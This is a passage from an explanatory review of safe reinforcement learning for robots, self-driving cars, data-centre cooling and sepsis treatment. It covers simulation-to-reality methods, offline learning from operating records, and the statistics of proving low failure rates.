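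Two simpler remedies, wider randomisation and a stricter training limit, failed on the race-car task. In simulation, As and colleagues extended the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with plain domain randomisation still broke the limit. Lowering the training limit to 7.5 or to zero reduced the real car's cost, but not enough. At zero, the algorithm could not find a policy that met the limit even during training, a difficulty SB-TRPO was designed to address. A stricter limit also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds it mainly where the simulators' predictions differ.

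The hardware tests mostly covered errors in the simulated physics. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position, and As and colleagues chose to constrain the Go1's joint angles partly because the robot can measure them accurately. The experiments did not include perception errors like those a warehouse robot faces when it has to find people with a camera. Five or ten trials per policy are also too few to rule out rare failures.

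The method needs little extra computation. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 on three simulated tasks, and the policies met the limit on all three when n was at least 8. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation. On one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, 5 million steps with SAC or 200 million with PPO took less than an hour. At 20 steps per second, a real robot would need about 116 days to take 200 million steps.

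### When the guarantee holds

As and colleagues prove that a policy will stay within its cost limit on the real machine if the penalty used in training is at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound for the worst simulator in the set. Their proof allows the simulator's physics to be wrong, whereas PS2-RL's proof requires exact equations of motion, but their guarantee covers only expected cost.

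Whether λv is large enough depends on a second result, which bounds the worst mismatch by

C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows.

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and ε limits how far the real machine's behaviour can be from the simulators' average behaviour. Adding simulators does not reduce ε. If every simulator leaves out a wet patch beside the loading door, v can be close to zero where the robot is most likely to slide. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, and As and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption v would underestimate the mismatch.

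A penalty on disagreement between simulators can still help with an error they all share, if the error occurs in the same situations as the disagreement. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a race car with a model that ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, then tested it in a simulator that included them. Only SPiDR met the limit, probably because the training simulators disagreed most about hard acceleration, so the policy learned to drive gently, which makes tyre forces matter less. The error caused by a wet patch isn't tied to disagreement in this way, because a robot can hit the patch at any speed.

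The bound also assumes that expected future cost changes gradually with the state. Near the corner of a shelf, a one-centimetre difference in position can determine whether the robot collides, so L is very large, and the penalty needed for the guarantee could prevent the robot from driving near shelves at all.

Nobody can calculate the right λ in advance, because that would require knowing the mismatch. As and colleagues recommend choosing a range in which λv is about as large as the ordinary cost. The user starts on the real machine with the largest value and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the real car, they tried λ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 met the limit with good performance. The first run is safe only if the starting λ is high enough, and the later steps tune λ on the real system. For a machine that works near people, it would be safer to stop lowering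 λ well before the cost reaches the limit.

### Safety from much more simulated experience

Another approach leaves out the cost limit and relies on a very large amount of simulated practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple using self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the traffic. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulates up to 150 vehicles in each world. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The run contains more than a trillion steps, about 5,000 times as many as SPiDR's longest runs.

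Safety is part of the reward, which combines progress towards a destination with penalties for collisions, leaving the lane and running red lights. Each penalty's size varies randomly between vehicles, so a car meets cautious drivers, drivers who ignore red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. The simulator also randomises how strongly each vehicle responds to its controls and adds noise to its motion.

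In a long simulated test, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For human drivers, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States, and one crash of any recorded kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The simulated distance is about 3.6 times the first figure and 120 times the second.

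However, the test was easier than training or real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise in the vehicles' motion, let the policy make decisions more often and set every driver to put safety first. Each car therefore encountered only cars running the same policy with the same priority on safety. The result shows that self-play can produce very stable simulated traffic, but it does not estimate a crash rate on public roads.

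Tests with recorded traffic are more informative. On Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that in five, the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision. In most of the others, simulated drivers swerved into the car or the scenario began mid-collision. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers less than 4,500 kilometres, or at most about 900 kilometres per avoidable collision. This exaggerates the risk of ordinary driving because recorded scenes include many difficult encounters. Even so, the difference between 900 and 3 million kilometres shows how strongly the incident rate depends on the test.

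More simulated practice can bring the simulated cost in SPiDR's bound close to zero, but it cannot remove the second term, which depends on how well the simulator matches the road. Suppose a policy has one incident per 3 million kilometres in simulation, and errors in the simulator cause another every 100,000 kilometres on the road. Eliminating every simulated incident would improve the real rate only from one per 97,000 kilometres to one per 100,000. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and that they would need methods for transferring the policy before making claims about the physical world.

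### From simulated traffic to real streets

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu tried to reproduce this approach with a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy in a real car. On a standard set of CARLA routes, their two policies earned driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Gigaflow policy. They used networks about a tenth the size and far less experience (57 and 630 years of driving), so the lower scores do not show that the original result was wrong. Their better policy collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow's, and its main problems were obeying traffic rules and finding its way.

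Some problems came from how the penalties were defined. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line. A more accurate model of tyres or brakes would not correct this, because the error is in the penalty rule.

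Other problems arose because the policy had been trained only with copies of itself. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached from a side road and had to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way instead. This works when both cars have learned the same habit, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first and could hit a car that pulled out. In 15% of scenes at pedestrian crossings, the car drove in front of a person already crossing.

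A small amount of human driving data may correct such habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play training to pull the policies towards human behaviour. The policies coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. However, recorded drivers cannot react to the car, so this tests only how the car responds to them.

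*DriveZero* (2026) describes how a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV ran a policy trained with self-play and extensive domain randomisation on a small fleet of cars in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. To teach the policy to cope with errors in the cars' perception software, the team added recorded output from that software to the training data. The deployment is evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real car among human drivers. It does not yet show how safe the policy is, because the team did not report how far the cars drove or how often a person had to intervene.

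## Learning from operating records

Many plants have no simulator accurate enough for training, but their control systems have stored years of sensor readings and commands. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these records alone, without trying anything on the real machine, so training cannot cause an accident. The risk comes when the trained policy takes control, because it may choose actions that nobody has tried.

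### Actions missing from the records

Each record contains a state, the action the old controller took, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. A critic learns from these records by bootstrapping, with the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The next state s′ comes from the record, but a′ is the action the new policy would take in s′. If the old controller never took that action, the critic's value for it is extrapolated from other data.

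In a server room where the fans have always run at 60% to 70% of full speed, the records show that slower fans use less energy. A critic trained on these records may rate 30% even higher, although the room would overheat at that speed. A policy learning on the real system would try 30%, and the critic's estimate would fall once the temperature rose. Offline, there is no data at 30% to correct the estimate, and training steers the policy towards whatever the critic rates highest.

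Bootstrapping then enlarges the error, as it does when a cost critic underestimates harm. Offline data may also contain no examples of harm for the cost critic to learn from. If the old controller never let the room overheat, every recorded cost is zero, and the critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero for every action, including switching off the fans.

Well-run plants tend to produce poor training data. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a commercial data centre in China, where the recorded fan speeds and valve openings covered only a narrow range because the staff seldom changed the controllers' temperature settings.

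### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Most offline methods make the policy pessimistic about actions outside the records. One simple way, used in a method called TD3+BC, is to penalise the distance from the recorded action a:

maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where λ sets how much the critic's prediction counts. (It is not a Lagrange multiplier here.) With a recorded fan speed of 0.65, moving to 0.60 has a penalty of 0.0025 and moving to 0.30 has a penalty of 0.1225, which is 49 times as large. The policy can still make small improvements, but the critic has to predict a very large gain to justify a big change.

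Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the critic's predictions for unrecorded actions. A third method, MOReL, learns a model of the system and treats any unfamiliar combination of state and action as the end of the episode, with a fixed penalty. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, quote a bound on how much this pessimistic model can still overrate a policy. Its main term is

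2γαR_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward per step and α is the model's largest error in predicting the next state. At γ = 0.99 this comes to 19,800αR_max. If rewards are never negative, the total reward cannot exceed 100R_max, so the bound guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.5%. Pessimism of this kind has to prove itself in tests.

When costs matter as well as rewards, the critics need to be pessimistic about both. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate extra state-action pairs by altering recorded ones, and use a classifier to pick out those that are unsafe or unfamiliar. They then train the reward critic to give these pairs low values and the cost critic to give them high ones. The classifier learns from the highest discounted cost within a fixed number of later steps, so it can mark an action as unsafe before any harm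 occurs. The method did well on safety in standard benchmarks, but Tao and colleagues did not test it on a working system.

A policy that is too pessimistic only repeats recorded actions, so it cannot do much better than the old controller. Zhan and colleagues consider existing offline methods too conservative for plants with limited data.

### Estimating a policy's results from old data

An operator will want to know how well a new policy works before letting it control anything. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old controller's records. The standard technique, importance weighting, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of

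(new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (old controller's probability of that action).

The average of weight times total reward is then correct on average. However, it can be wildly wrong for any particular set of records.

Suppose an old controller runs a fan slow or fast with equal probability, and a new policy runs it slow 80% of the time. Each slow step multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each fast step by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The squared factor averages 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so the variance of the weights after H steps is 1.36ᴴ − 1. The table shows how quickly the records become useless as H grows. Its last column gives the number of episodes under the new policy that would be about as informative as 1,000 recorded ones.

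| Steps in an episode | Duration at one decision every five minutes | Variance of the weights | Equivalent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 0.36 | 735 |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 21 | 46 |
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 468 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 4.8 million | Fewer than 1 |

In about one in 1,024 ten-step episodes, the fan is slow throughout. Each of these episodes has a weight of 110, so together they supply about 11% of the total weight. The estimate changes considerably if the records contain none of them, or three.

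Importance weighting also requires the old controller to have varied its actions at random. A controller that follows fixed rules always does the same thing in the same situation, so its records contain no examples of the alternatives. An engineer can instead fit a model to the records and calculate what a different action would have done, but the answer depends on the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses this method to estimate how much cooling energy one site could have saved in 2023. It predicts only one step ahead, which keeps errors from accumulating. Even so, the estimate falls from 126.8 megawatt-hours to 82.1 when the savings are capped, and to 13.4 when it includes only the changes that pass the strictest checks.

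### Two commercial buildings

Live trials avoid these problems, and the best-documented industrial ones concern cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the policy controlled the plant that chills water for cooling. Every five minutes, it set 12 values, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running.

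The algorithm, called BCOOLER, predicts energy use for each possible combination of settings and the highest or lowest value each restricted sensor reading will reach. It scores up to 100,000 combinations at a time, discards those it expects to break a limit, and normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Ten networks make the predictions, and the algorithm adds a margin where they disagree, much as an ensemble of cost critics does. BCOOLER made an exploratory choice 5% of the time and retrained every day on the new data, so it was not purely offline.

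The exploration proved necessary because the old rule-based controller had left many settings unchanged throughout the records. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load, without using the settings. Their prediction errors were low, but their predictions did not distinguish good settings from bad ones.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one when little cooling is needed. They then cut the sensor readings that the networks used from 176 to 50, which sometimes increased the overall prediction error but made the networks respond to the settings. Some effects still did not appear until they discarded the old controller's data and trained only on data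 from BCOOLER's operation, which was about a tenth as much.

The team also had to write down 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings, which the building managers had never needed to state precisely. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

Sensors drifted as well. At times a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the chillers' shared pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the pipe's sensor would read 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. This saves energy if the pipe's sensor is accurate, but breaks the limit if it is not.

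The old controller remained available throughout and took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. An operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on. The research team or Trane could also stop BCOOLER at any time.

BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was already close to full capacity. It stayed within most limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did, so the trials do not show that it can run without violations.

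Google's own data centres are often cited as an earlier success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as evidence but not the data centres, because it found no public primary source confirming that their controller uses reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres.

### 2,000 hours in a production data centre

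Zhan and colleagues went further by training their policy entirely on records and running it in a working data centre, in two server rooms that host a large Chinese video site. Air-cooling units along the sides of each room blow air past pipes of cold water and into the aisles between the servers. Every five minutes, the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening, a total of 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Its input is about 80 numbers, mainly temperatures, humidity and the servers' power use.

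The records covered 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). Standard offline benchmarks often provide a million samples for much simpler tasks.

The reward subtracts penalties for fan speed, valve opening and heat. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% saves about 27%. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, the heat penalty is proportional to

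ln(1 + e^(T − 25)),

where T is the reading and 25°C is the limit. This term is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so the policy has a reason to keep some distance from the limit. A similar penalty applies to the air leaving each cooling unit.

### The physics-informed model

Zhan and colleagues made up for the narrow records by building some knowledge of the room into a model of its temperatures. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information only along chosen connections. Engineers connected each sensor to its neighbours and to the nearby cooling units, so the network did not have to learn from data which unit cools which aisle.

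The model also has to give consistent answers forwards and backwards in time. One network, f, predicts the change from the current compressed state z to the next one, z′. Another, g, predicts the change from z′ back to z. The two should cancel out, so the training penalises

(f(z, a) + g(z′, a))².

If f predicts a change of 0.5, the penalty is zero when g predicts −0.5 and 0.09 when g predicts −0.2. The policy's training also includes this penalty, alongside the TD3+BC penalty for departing from recorded actions. Among unrecorded actions, training therefore favors those for which the model's forward and backward predictions agree.

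Both networks learn from the same records and could make the same error, so their agreement does not prove that a prediction is right. Still, the graph structure and the consistency penalty each reduced the model's prediction errors, and on a small test installation the policy trained with the penalty used clearly less energy than the one trained without it.

### Protections and results

The protections were mostly procedural. Before release, the team evaluated candidate policies on old data and inspected the commands they would have given. The data centre's operator then let the policy control four units in a room, later six, and finally all of them. Until that last stage, the conventional controllers ran the remaining units. The software removed faulty sensor readings and averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden changes. Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic return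 to the conventional controllers like the one in the Trane trials.

The policy also had no cost limit or safety filter. Only the penalties in the reward discouraged unsafe actions, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be enough under unusual conditions.

They measured efficiency by the energy use of the cooling units as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| | Conventional controllers | Policy on four units | Policy on six units | Policy on all units |
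|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32–4.42% | 3.62–3.68% | 3.63% | 3.40% |
| Room B | 6.03–6.04% | 5.16–5.19% | 5.06% | 4.85% |

The reported savings were 14% to 21%. The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit.

The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers and cooling towers that supply their cold water. The saving is roughly 1% of the servers' electricity. The policy mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have moved some energy use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two short tests and saw no noticeable change in water pump speed or incoming water temperature.

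The figures for all units are also less certain than those for four units. They compare 24 hours under the policy in Room A and about 55 hours in Room B, in late October and November, with a few hours of conventional control in May. A longer comparison in Room B is more convincing. The policy ran four units for two weeks, then the conventional controllers ran them for two weeks. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Both kept the cold aisles below 25°C, so the trial shows that the policy maintained safety with less energy, but not that it improved safety.

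An operator would not let weaker methods run in a production room, so the team compared the methods on its test installation, which had 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. The temperature never exceeded the limit under Zhan and colleagues' policy. CQL saved energy but often let the servers' air get too warm. It is pessimistic about unrecorded actions, but recorded actions can also be unsafe.

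### Training in a simulator instead

Meta preferred to train in a simulator because it considered learning on the live system too risky. In 2024 it described a policy that adjusts a single setting, the amount of air supplied to the servers. Starting from recorded situations, the software tries many airflows in a physics-based simulator of the building and trains the policy to choose those with the best results. This method tests actions missing from the records and covers weather that a site has not yet had, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

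The policy has controlled the airflow directly at a pilot site since 2021. On average, it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within the permitted range. Meta was extending the method to its other data centres. Its description gives less detail than the other two about how it compared the policy with the old controller, so the savings are harder to assess.

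DCVerse, a platform from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep matched to one plant using its sensor data. DCVerse trains a collection of policies in the twin and tests each proposed action there. An expert can then approve or change the action before the plant carries it out. The reported case study tested the policies only in the twin, where the best one saved 4.09% of cooling energy and met every temperature and humidity limit. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, nearly half the predicted saving, so the saving in a live trial could be noticeably different.

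Most work in the field has not been tried on real systems. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production site.

### Why cooling was manageable

Cooling is a favourable case partly because temperatures change slowly. A decision every five minutes is enough, and an operator or a conventional controller has time to step in after a bad one. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, by contrast, covers 450 metres in five minutes.

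The policies also controlled few settings, with one at Meta, 12 in the Trane trials and 22 in the largest server room. At Meta and in the Trane trials, existing controllers applied the settings, so the policies never controlled the equipment directly.

A thermometer directly measures whether a server's air supply is too warm, whereas a robot needs a learned detector to recognise a near miss. Brief violations of the limits are also usually tolerable. Luo and colleagues were allowed small violations, and air that is half a degree too warm for five minutes rarely ruins a server.

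Finally, every plant already had a controller that could keep it safe without help. The learned policy only had to save energy, and switching it off meant a higher electricity bill.

No experiment has separated these factors, but electricity grids offer a partial comparison. Grids have plenty of sensors and conventional controls, yet most of their limits on voltage and power flow apply at every instant. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on real systems was rare and mainly confined to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings. This suggests that good sensors and a conventional controller are not enough when there is little time to correct a mistake.

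### Treatment policies from hospital records

Hospitals have reason to use offline learning, since they hold large sets of records and cannot let an algorithm experiment on patients. However, their records are much harder to learn from than a cooling plant's. A plant's energy use is recorded every five minutes, while a patient's most important outcome, survival or death, is recorded only once and may come weeks after the treatment.

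The records are also confounded, meaning that the reasons doctors choose a treatment can themselves affect the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect. Of 100 mildly ill patients, 10% die, and doctors give the drug to 20 of them. Of 100 severely ill patients, 50% die, and doctors give it to 80. There are 2 + 40 = 42 deaths among the 100 treated patients and 8 + 10 = 18 among the 100 untreated ones, so the drug appears to more than double the death rate. Comparing patients of equal severity removes the error, but only if the records show how ill each patient was. Cooling records have less of this problem because the controller acts only on sensor readings, which the system also stores.

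Much of the medical work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. The strongest recent study of a learned treatment policy, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examines when to add vasopressin, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), the policy learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The researchers then tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere, a demanding check on whether it had merely learned local habits.

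According to Lesnick's summary for clinicians, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The policy also recommended starting it earlier (a median of four hours after the onset of shock, against five) and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of comparable patients would otherwise have died, this odds ratio corresponds to about 35% dying.

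The difference is large, but nobody assigned these patients to follow the policy. Their doctors happened to make the same choices it would have made, perhaps for reasons that also improved survival. The policy and the doctors must also have disagreed about at least 56% of patients (87% minus 31%). Much of the policy's advice therefore concerns a treatment that those patients never received.

*ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, explains the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for a result. The E-value is about 1.46 for an odds ratio of 0.81 and a common outcome, so a factor missing from the records could explain the whole benefit if it made both matching treatment and survival about 1.46 times as likely. A doctor's impression at the bedside could plausibly have that much influence.

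Evidence from outside the study is mixed. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this policy's rule for when to start the drug, so they do not refute it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any fixed starting time. Lesnick calls the study interesting but not yet a reason to change practice. A randomised trial of the policy would be much more informative than analysing another set of records.

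Other medical studies have the same limitation. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CQL to choose steroid doses, training on one hospital database and testing on another. Their policy makes one decision a day, so ten days of treatment involve only ten decisions. This limits the growth in variance that makes long episodes hard to evaluate. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes a policy that was trained on more than 26,000 cases to choose ventilator settings and did well in off-policy evaluation. Pessimism keeps such policies close to the treatments in the data, but it cannot correct for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing those treatments.

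Doctors can reject bad advice, much as a conventional controller can take over a cooling plant. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this safeguard works. They first checked an AI system's advice against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice improved on the doctors' decisions overall but was significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors would most want help.

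They then showed advice on six complex decisions to 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the advice would have reduced that to 31.8%. Human review therefore caught many of the system's mistakes, but it required expert judgement on each case, and the physicians still often missed the best treatment.

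## Testing a policy before and after release

A physician can reject bad advice from a policy, but people can't check each action of a robot that acts many times a second, so they need evidence about its failure rate before relying on it. A test with no failures can rule out a high failure rate, but showing that the rate is low enough for use around people takes an enormous number of trials.

### The limit after a run without failures

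Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a run is very unlikely, so testers can rule out every value of p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If testers measure in hours, n is the number of hours and p is the number of failures per hour.

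| Evidence without a failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 trials, as with each policy on the real walking robot | 26% of trials |
| 10,000 episodes, as with the simulated drone | 0.03% of episodes |
| 2,000 hours, as in the server rooms | One failure per 670 hours |
| 3 million hours | One failure per million hours |

The drone figure pools ten policies with 1,000 episodes each. For any one of those policies, the limit is 0.3%.

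A single machine would have to run continuously for about 342 years without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails at most once per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots could show this in about four months if none of them failed. One failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the total hours run, so the fleet would need about six and a half months.

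*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of failures. Its procedure is for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor and cannot inspect it. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the cost limit. Missed goals count because a policy could otherwise look safe by ending every episode early. The buyer repeats the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise. The levels at which the upper limit on the failure rate stays below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, form the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the buyer can approve the policy.

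The bound requires independent trials. GS and colleagues get them by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) also assumes independent trials and notes that correlated or adaptively chosen trials require a different calculation.

A working plant cannot be reset every hour, so its hours of operation are not independent trials. If a cooling policy could fail only in heatwaves, and 2,000 hours of operation include three of them, the operator has three relevant trials. Even if the policy fails in none of them, the upper limit on its probability of failure is 63% per heatwave, which is almost no assurance. The limit of one failure per 670 hours is therefore optimistic unless the 2,000 hours included every condition that could cause a failure.

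Conditions also have to stay the same. A robot's record in an empty warehouse does not limit its failure rate once people return.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to deaths on American roads, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

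Testers need a longer distance because real cars will have some crashes and because developers usually want to show that their cars are better than human drivers. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about 96 failures. The table gives the distances for three kinds of failure, all at 95% confidence. The distances in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

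| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the distance in the first cell. It counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The distance is ample for comparing injury crashes, but Waymo acknowledges that it is still too short for a claim about deaths. An independent study of four cities, summarised in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind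 people normally report to the police.

This record measures a complete service, including its sensors, many software releases and remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. It therefore does not test safe reinforcement learning or isolate the effect of training under a cost limit.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no collisions or injuries, so the problem would not have shown up in crash statistics alone.

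Test miles are rarely the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes a reply to Kalra and Paddock that starts from the confidence engineers have before road tests begin. Suppose a warehouse robot has one accident per 10 million hours if its braking system is sound and one per 1,000 hours if the system has a hidden fault. Inspections leave a 10% chance of a fault. A faulty robot has only a 5% chance of running 3,000 hours without an accident, so after such a run the chance of a fault falls to about 0.55%. The expected rate is then about one accident per 180,000 hours. The zero-failure formula, which ignores the inspections, gives an upper limit of one accident per 1,000 hours.

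The improvement comes mostly from the assumptions. If the inspections had left a 50% chance of a fault, the same run would give an expected rate of one accident per 21,000 hours. The calculation would also leave out a third possibility that nobody considered, such as a camera that fails in low sun. According to the same message, strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

### Looking for failures on purpose

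Most trials in random testing cover easy situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, describes a way to choose harder ones. Its main example is a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than training took.

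A policy falls far more often early in training, and those falls show which starting postures are difficult. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these early records to predict the probability of a fall from the starting posture. They then drew a batch of random postures, tested the finished policy on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the policy fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, using track shapes instead of postures. The table gives typical numbers of episodes.

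| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three (humanoid) | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three (car) | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, finding a fall took six minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the process was still about 61 times as fast.

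Finding a failure does not show how common it is, because the tester has deliberately made failures common. Importance sampling corrects for this. Each failure counts with a weight equal to

(how often its conditions occur in normal use) / (how often they occur in the test).

Suppose wet floors account for one warehouse trip in 1,000, and the robot crashes on 1% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary test trips would most likely contain no crash. If the tester runs half of the 10,000 trips on wet floors, about 50 end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, the real share of wet-floor trips divided by their share in the test. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000.

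These weights are more stable than those in off-policy evaluation because the tester changes only the starting conditions, so each episode's weight is a single ratio. Uesato and colleagues showed that the most precise estimate comes from testing each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two floors are equally common but failure is 100 times as likely on one, that floor should get ten times as many tests.

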